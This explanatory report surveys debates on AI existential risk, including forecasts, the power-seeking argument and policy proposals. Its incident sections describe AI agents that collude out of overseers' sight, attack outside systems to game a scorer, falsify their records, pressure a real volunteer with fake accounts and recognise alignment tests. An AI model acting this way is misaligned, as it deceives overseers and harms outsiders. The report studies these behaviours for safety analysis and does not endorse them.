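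Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men. Neither survey measured which futures the public wants, so they call for more research on that. Their best example is a sustainable and fair society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress. Because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, this society would be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

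They also argue that Ord's plan for humanity is circular. Ord wants to make the world safe from existential risk first and then reflect at length on what humanity's potential is, but nobody can tell which risks threaten that potential without already having some idea of what it is.

These assumptions affect policy. Cremer and Kemp note that *The Precipice* names AI as the largest risk of the next century but recommends research on making AGI safe, rather than recommending a moratorium or asking citizens what they want. They would separate the science of what might kill everyone from the ethics of what sort of future is best, and let the public deliberate on which risks are worth taking. An inspectorate could enforce the public's decision, but its technical staff would have no mandate to decide which risks to take.

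Cremer and Kemp think most people would agree that extinction is worth avoiding, so their criticism counts more against a treaty built on "humanity's potential" than against one that mentions only human survival.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which they count as a "normal" technology even though it transformed the economy. New methods change society only after companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around them. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners first had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, which would leave time to adapt.

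They also think people will keep control, because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get to run a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true chance might be zero and further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the question.

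Their policy is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. The alternative is non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models openly. In the case of phishing, a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a charity or a thief. Restricting the model therefore either blocks honest users or fails to stop criminals, while email filters and secure browsers work whoever wrote the message. Non-proliferation also creates a single point of failure, because one leaked model can defeat it.

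Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, after the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, questioned whether AI is normal. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified "extraordinary" government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reply that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a better justification, the more it does three things:

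- restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm;
- burdens people other than those who would do the harm;
- bypasses the normal democratic process.

Proponents of this account point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Although anyone could download these programs, defenders gained the most because they knew their own systems. Schools, hospitals and power grids now need similar help against AI-assisted attacks. To guard against engineered germs, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also stop a terrorist who never used AI.

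Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. They estimate that the best models are a few months ahead of those anyone can use. They play down how hard it is to make advanced chips, but a chip shortage limits who can train a model more than who can run a released one.

They admit that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government is bad at providing all three. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily than he can secure every hospital.

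The events of 2026 only partly fit the account in *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper located AI's risks mainly in deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, though, which would support the paper's emphasis on resilience. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes a more basic premise, that advanced AI would spread slowly through the economy once it existed. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would also offer little protection if the danger came from a developer's own research system.

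Narayanan (2026) himself now says, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sharp break with the past. In September he wrote that people can stay in control as long as they keep enough points of oversight in the research process, but that full self-improvement could end that control. He called this closed loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He doubts that it would produce superintelligence, but his target is close to the one in Casar's proposed "skinny bill".

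### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate "ethical" from "existential" risks, because ethical risks can turn into existential ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the familiar story of a sudden takeover "decisive" risk. In "accumulative" risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She uses the standard definition of existential catastrophe but describes a different way it could happen.

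Her example is set in 2035 and needs no superintelligence. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Fake video becomes almost impossible to detect. Propagandists tailor lies to each person, and social divisions deepen.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power and communications systems.
3. Governments respond with mass surveillance. People censor themselves and lose trust in institutions and the press.
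4. AI-designed financial products and high-speed trading make markets fragile.
5. A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and errors in AI systems spread the damage to hospitals and communications.
6. Because people no longer believe official information, governments struggle to restore order. Countries fail to help one another, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

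An example with invented numbers shows how the early steps make the last ones possible. Suppose society can recover from any shock smaller than 100, and the blackout is a shock of 60. If propaganda, lost trust and fragile markets each lower that limit by 15, it falls to 55, and society cannot recover from the blackout. If reformers had solved any one of these problems, the limit would have been 70 and society would have recovered.

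No single model causes this catastrophe, so inspecting the largest training runs would not prevent it. Kasirzadeh wants decisive risk governed by treaties like those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of local and regional bodies, similar to environmental agencies, that would monitor AI's effects in their areas. They might track how far hospitals depend on one supplier's AI, or whether trading programs have made a market less stable. Developers would also use a checklist to record how their projects contribute to wider risks.

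The last step of Kasirzadeh's scenario is the hardest to defend. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and she replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But most of the world's economies recovered from the pandemic, so it is better evidence that shocks spread than that their effects are permanent. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. She considers this complexity an advantage because it is realistic, and suggests studying it with computer simulations. Until someone builds them, regulators cannot use her account to judge how close society is to the limit.

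Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in slow, systemic harm but think it is unlikely to be existential. They also say her scenario relies heavily on cyberattackers, whereas their own worry is about AI increasing inequality through ordinary capitalism.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and his colleagues described a slower catastrophe, which they called gradual disempowerment. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions. It produces more and more of the culture people consume, and may exploit their weaknesses. Governments come to run on AI, efficiently but without meaningful democratic participation. Institutions gradually stop serving human interests, and people cannot reverse the change.

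This version explains better than a blackout does why the harm could be permanent. A state that needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to give some weight to what they want. If AI supplied all three, a strike or a mutiny would do the state little harm, and people would lose their usual means of demanding reform, even if the power supply never failed.

Monitoring would therefore have to cover institutions as well as AI systems. Governments could track what share of public decisions people still make, whether citizens can appeal to a human official, and how much public revenue still comes from human work. Inspecting individual models would not reveal these changes.

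Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out how society would respond. He accepts that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback between the economy, politics and technology, but objects that all of this feedback makes matters worse and that hardly anyone in their scenarios resists. People who see AI taking jobs may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use it, and their opponents may organise too. The campaigns for a ban in 2026 are one example of such resistance.

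People also act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause upheaval, a "social singularity", before anyone builds it. If he is right, a smooth loss of human power is less likely, but the future is not necessarily safer, since the resistance could turn into serious conflict.

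Resistance also has to come in time. Workers can pressure employers by striking while their labor is still needed, but not once AI can do their jobs. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit's group could accept much of it and still fear the later stages.

### Development first: AI policy in Africa

In 2026, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of how African governments talk about AI, opens with this remark. The study covers 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten countries and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as the national AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union's continental strategy.

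Iluobe and Selvan read each strategy in full and rated it by hand, because there were too few strategies for reliable computer analysis. They rated its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and how detailed its plans were. "Proximate" safety covers near-term problems such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime. "Structural" safety covers concentrated power, weakened democratic control and advanced AI with goals that conflict with human welfare.

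All 13 national strategies strongly emphasize development. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy. The emphasis on safety varies much more.

| Attention to safety | National strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

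When governments discussed safety, they nearly always meant immediate problems. This is understandable, since altered audio and automated accounts had already inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. Leaders' speeches could differ from official strategies. Ethiopia's leaders said little about safety in their speeches, although the country's strategy covered it fairly closely.

The ratings depend on two people's judgement. Iluobe and Selvan also warn that public documents show what governments want to emphasise rather than what they do. The boundary between their categories is uncertain too. Kenya's strategy lists the power of technology platforms as a problem, which seems to describe the concentrated power that Iluobe and Selvan call structural. Since they studied only African documents, they cannot show that governments elsewhere would score higher.

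Iluobe and Selvan do not endorse the priorities they found. They reject the idea that safety is a luxury for rich countries, because poor countries already suffer from disinformation and may become permanently dependent on foreign technology. They want African governments to take part in international safety forums now, while others are still writing the rules. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and tests designed elsewhere often work badly in African languages and conditions.

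A government that puts development first would also want an international agreement to give it a share in computing power, training and the ability to test AI in its own languages. An inspectorate would provide none of these. Inspectors would have almost nothing to visit in Africa, which accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. African governments might still gain from inspections abroad, since an escaped AI agent can attack a ministry in Nairobi as easily as one in Canberra. But they would have more reason to join the agreement and enforce its rules if membership also gave them access to computing power, training and testing.

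### Must these measures compete with preventing extinction?

Many of the measures would help whichever account of the danger is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list several "no regret" policies that someone who fears extinction could also support, including early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Kasirzadeh adds that methods can move between the two fields. For example, researchers have adapted work on understanding biased models to study dangerous ones.

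Other measures do conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise can settle these cases, because a defence against one danger may increase another.

| Measure | Present or gradual harms | Risk from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Give courts and regulators evidence | Give early warning of deception or escape |
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Limits crime and the spread of failures | Slows an attack, but might not stop a superintelligence |
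| Licences for a few large developers | Could entrench those companies | Make dangerous projects easier to supervise |
| Open release of powerful models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Limits on fully automated AI research | Keep people involved in decisions | Close one fast route to superintelligence |

The conflict over open models is the most difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and open release for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Someone who accepts MIRI's argument would reply that changing course later cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

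Attention and money are limited too. A legislature that spends a year on superintelligence may postpone a law on surveillance. Researchers have tested whether talk of extinction really distracts people from present harms. An authority could ease the conflict between these priorities by leaving other subjects alone, as OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have done. National courts could still apply liability and competition law to the companies it inspected, as long as governments did not treat a safety certificate as a defence.

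## How strong is the evidence that superintelligence threatens human survival?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so all the evidence about what one would do is indirect. It consists of a philosophical argument that advanced AI would seek power, experts' estimates of the risk, and the behaviour of existing, weaker systems. Critics have identified a fairly specific gap in the argument. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster range from about one in a thousand to one in five, partly because surveys ask different questions. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents broke rules to finish their tasks, but none came close to permanently harming humanity.

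### The power-seeking argument

MIRI's case for a ban is one version of an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out step by step in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's six premises, which in slightly simpler words say that by 2070:

1. Possibility: people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, powerful AI systems that can plan and act for themselves.
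2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

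Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Much of the argument rests on instrumental convergence, the claim, made in MIRI's case, that power is useful for almost any goal. It supports Power-Seeking directly, and it also supports Alignment Difficulty, because if nearly every useful goal makes power attractive, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that doesn't.

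### The gap between wanting power and taking over

Thorstad thinks writers on instrumental convergence run together three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

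Thorstad disputes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, a claim which the power-seeking argument depends on. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even fewer people want to rule the world. He leaves Possibility, Disempowerment and Catastrophe for others to dispute.

One argument that superintelligence threatens human survival starts from misalignment. Thorstad accepts that developers will build misaligned systems, but argues that most misalignment could be trivial. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighed everything else.

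Small errors of this kind are common in training. Researchers rewarded one program for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the same kind of error on a larger scale, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them.

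Thorstad replies that the real examples involve very simple programs, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and received a refusal to give people tumours, with an explanation of why doing so would be wrong.

The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power an agent has in a situation *s* as

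Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the value of the best plan available from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values the future. E averages over the different rewards the agent might have. An agent is powerful in this sense if it is well placed to get whatever it might want.

Turner's group proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, a situation with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer. Shutting down leaves only one option. Suppose an agent can either shut down or reach any of 99 other outcomes, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be the one it values most. The agent will then avoid shutdown with 99% probability.

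Thorstad raises three objections. Avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, since an agent might want "power" in Turner's sense in order to save the whales. He then imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If 1,000 of the 1,099 outcomes (91%) are in Dreamland, the same reasoning predicts that most agents will go there and stay. That seems absurd, because a clever agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. Counting outcomes is not a good way to predict what an agent would do.

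His last objection is that training does not pick goals at random. A person who meets an old woman crossing the street could rob, blackmail or murder her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. But a decent person does not become more likely to commit a crime because more crimes are possible.

These objections lower the estimated risk but don't remove it. For example, cutting Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 20% and Power-Seeking from 65% to 30% would reduce Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 1.2%. The objections also don't address dangers that don't require AI to seek power, such as a tyrant with obedient AI or the slow accumulation of smaller harms.

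### A reply to Thorstad

Defenders of Carlsmith's premise can point out that it requires only some misaligned systems to seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. If companies deployed 1,000 separately trained systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

This reply makes Disempowerment harder to defend, because 999 well-behaved systems might help people stop the one that misbehaves. If the systems share a training method, they would tend to be safe or unsafe together, so the 63% is too high, but if they were unsafe, there would be no well-behaved systems to help.

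Defenders can also distinguish knowing what is right from doing it. GPT-4o's answer about tumours shows that a model can describe the right action when asked, but not what it would do in the middle of a long task with a reward at the end. Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks come from human nature and upbringing, and the dispute is over whether training gives an AI anything as reliable.

Superintelligence could still be dangerous even if a proof of the danger fails, and people who want a ban because of a 10% risk do not need a proof. Thorstad answers that such unusual policy interest needs a correspondingly strong argument. He allows that defenders might supply one by making more specific assumptions about how developers build and train AI. That seems right, and it means that abstract reasoning about goals will not settle the matter and that evidence about what training produces counts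 for more.

### What experts estimate

For years the most quoted figures came from the research group AI Impacts. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave much higher answers.

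AI Impacts asked other respondents for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. This is strange because losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than AI causing the outcome at all. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many were guessing and that the wording influenced their guesses.

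In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field looked at why they disagree about the risk. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Worried people may seek out the arguments, or the arguments may persuade people who hear them, though Thorstad knows them well and is unconvinced.

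The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that tried to resolve experts' disagreements by offering prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The specialists put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. The two groups still disagreed after four months of argument.

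Their record since then does not show which group to trust. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the groups about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters did badly on AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. People who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate its danger, but not necessarily.

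More recent forecasts suggest that slow timelines are not the main reason for superforecasters' optimism. In spring 2026 the institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The comparison is rough because the panel was different from the one in 2022.

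### How the question changes the answer

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The specialists' median estimate of the risk from AI was 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe. The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.38% and about 2%.

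Neither definition covers a permanent tyranny in which most people survive, but AI Impacts' phrase "severe disempowerment" would. Its 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are therefore estimates of different outcomes by different groups of people.

In its newest questions, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asks for the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's people, first from any source and then directly from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses roughly that share as the threshold for a catastrophic risk, not an existential one, so it would be wrong to report the answers as the risk of extinction.

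The time limit on a forecast can matter even more. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes (extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being), the estimates were 40% and 30%, and the more than 160-fold difference almost disappeared. The sceptics saw a substantial long-term risk but doubted that AI would do something so extreme so soon.

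| Who answered | Outcome | Time limit | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | The same outcome, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| Tournament specialists and superforecasters (2022) | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% and 0.38% |
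| Tournament specialists and superforecasters (2022) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% and about 2% |
| Concerned and sceptical groups (*Roots of Disagreement*) | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |
| Concerned and sceptical groups (*Roots of Disagreement*) | AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being | 1,000 years | 40% and 30% |

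A campaigner who quotes 10% and an opponent who quotes 0.38% can both be reporting a survey accurately. Medians also don't show how widely individual estimates vary. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that the tournament's individual estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Another reader pointed out that people who doubt the danger are unlikely to attend a summit about it, so a survey of attendees will produce high estimates.

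These figures show that many informed people regard the danger as real, but they are poor evidence of its size. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past extinctions, and people whose short-term forecasts are about equally good give estimates of this risk that differ by a factor of eight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are better evidence about what training produces. OpenAI had given AI agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

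The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

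Most of this effort was unnecessary because the agents, though capable enough to organise hundreds of participants, were wrong about basic facts of their situation. They had soon worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but they believed the scorer would check whether they had found them honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

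METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed, published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the brief, researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

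The panel's simpler explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Its more worrying explanation is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Both can be true, but better security would address only the first. The panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says the brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The panel does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

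### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute

In a second incident that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set several models a hacking challenge with internet access and some safety filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 attempts an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did so in nine of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

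Mythos 5 had described the volunteer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. They replayed the episode in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the volunteer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone real, but it continued the attack every time they let it carry on with its task, even with all 16 pieces of evidence.

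This weakens Thorstad's use of GPT-4o. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models say and what they do depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the volunteer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Still, a model's moral answers in conversation evidently don't reliably predict how it will act during a long task.

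Other results fit Thorstad's view better. When the researchers added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it complied in 22 of 25 attempts. It attacked to finish an assigned exercise, and nothing in the study suggests that it sought power for any further purpose. In Thorstad's terms, this is Goal Pursuit with too few limits on the means used, which is still far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

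Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, and six of them sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 and two older models stopped short mainly because of practical obstacles, not because they judged the attack harmful, so more capable models with the same habits might go further. All these tests involved hacking, and the researchers give no evidence that models behave this way in other work. An agent told to break into one computer departs less from its task by attacking a second than an agent told to balance a company's accounts would.

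Such incidents may also be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found the four it already knew about, but no others as bad or worse. That ratio doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it can, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and most of the records showed no sign of internet access. In AISI's exercise, where models had internet access, Mythos 5 overstepped about one time in five.

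### From a break-in to a permanent catastrophe

To cause an existential catastrophe by itself, an AI system would have to keep running while people tried to stop it. It would need money, computing power or human helpers, and would have to defeat or outlast governments that had noticed the danger. The damage would also have to be permanent. The agents of July 2026 did none of this. Traffic on the message board fell sharply after many agents' runs ended, and AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it.

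In *Sovereign Agents*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has tried to describe how an AI might go further, along what it calls "the pathway to irreversible loss of control". Euronews reported the warning in November in *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). The pathway is a scenario that no agent is known to have completed. However, the reassuring record covers only the incidents people noticed. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

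Both sides of the policy debate can fit the same incidents into their view. Supporters of an international authority care most that an American company's agents can attack systems anywhere. The UN panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Supporters of a ban see the incidents as confirmation, in systems that people could still switch off, that training produces goals nobody intended. Both interpretations could hold even if the agents were never close to causing a catastrophe.

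Supporters of national control can point out that the companies and a national institute found the problems, stopped them and changed their procedures without a world body. Critics of the industry object to the word "rogue", which Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The word can draw attention away from the companies that ran the agents, though a better word would not change what METR found in the records.

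### What should change a reader's mind?

How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on how much more likely they were if superintelligence is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose a reader starts at 5% and thinks the incidents were twice as likely if superintelligence is dangerous. The odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, which is about 9.5%. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and agrees about the evidence reaches only 0.24%. To reach 20%, that sceptic would have to think the incidents were about 200 times as likely if superintelligence is dangerous. A reader who thinks careless security would have produced the same incidents either way should not change their estimate.

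The participants in *Roots of Disagreement* looked for questions that would settle their argument by 2030. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

The evidence of danger would be stronger than any so far if an agent gathered money or computing power that none of its tasks required, or kept working secretly after its task had ended. The same would be true if agents doing ordinary office work deceived their users as readily as the hacking agents deceived their scorer. Such behaviour would be especially worrying if it returned in more capable models after developers had fixed their security and trained against it, because that would suggest a lasting problem with training rather than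 a few careless tests.

The most reassuring result would be for models to break fewer rules as they become more capable, including when they have no reason to think anyone is testing them. Anthropic's newer models did attack less often in AISI's scenarios, but they also recognised more often that the scenario might be a test of alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at spotting tests. Reading a model's reasoning does not fully solve this problem. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its attempts, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45% of the time.

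## What talk of extinction does to public opinion and policy

Critics overstate the evidence that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms and serve the companies that build it, and campaigners overstate the evidence that the warnings win support for strong rules. In experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently make readers care less about present harms. Most Americans want strict rules for AI whether or not a pollster mentions extinction, and other dangers seem to influence them more. The companies have opposed several of the strict rules that seemed to follow from their own warnings.

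### Do people forget present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into several premises. Proponents hold that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and brings technology executives into the debate, and that these effects keep people from dealing with present harms. Each premise is a causal claim. Investment did rise as people began to talk about extinction, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both.

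In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the narrower claim that reading about extinction makes people worry less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

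The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
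| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

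The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2. It was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level after correction and did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement rather than one chosen at random. Participants also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

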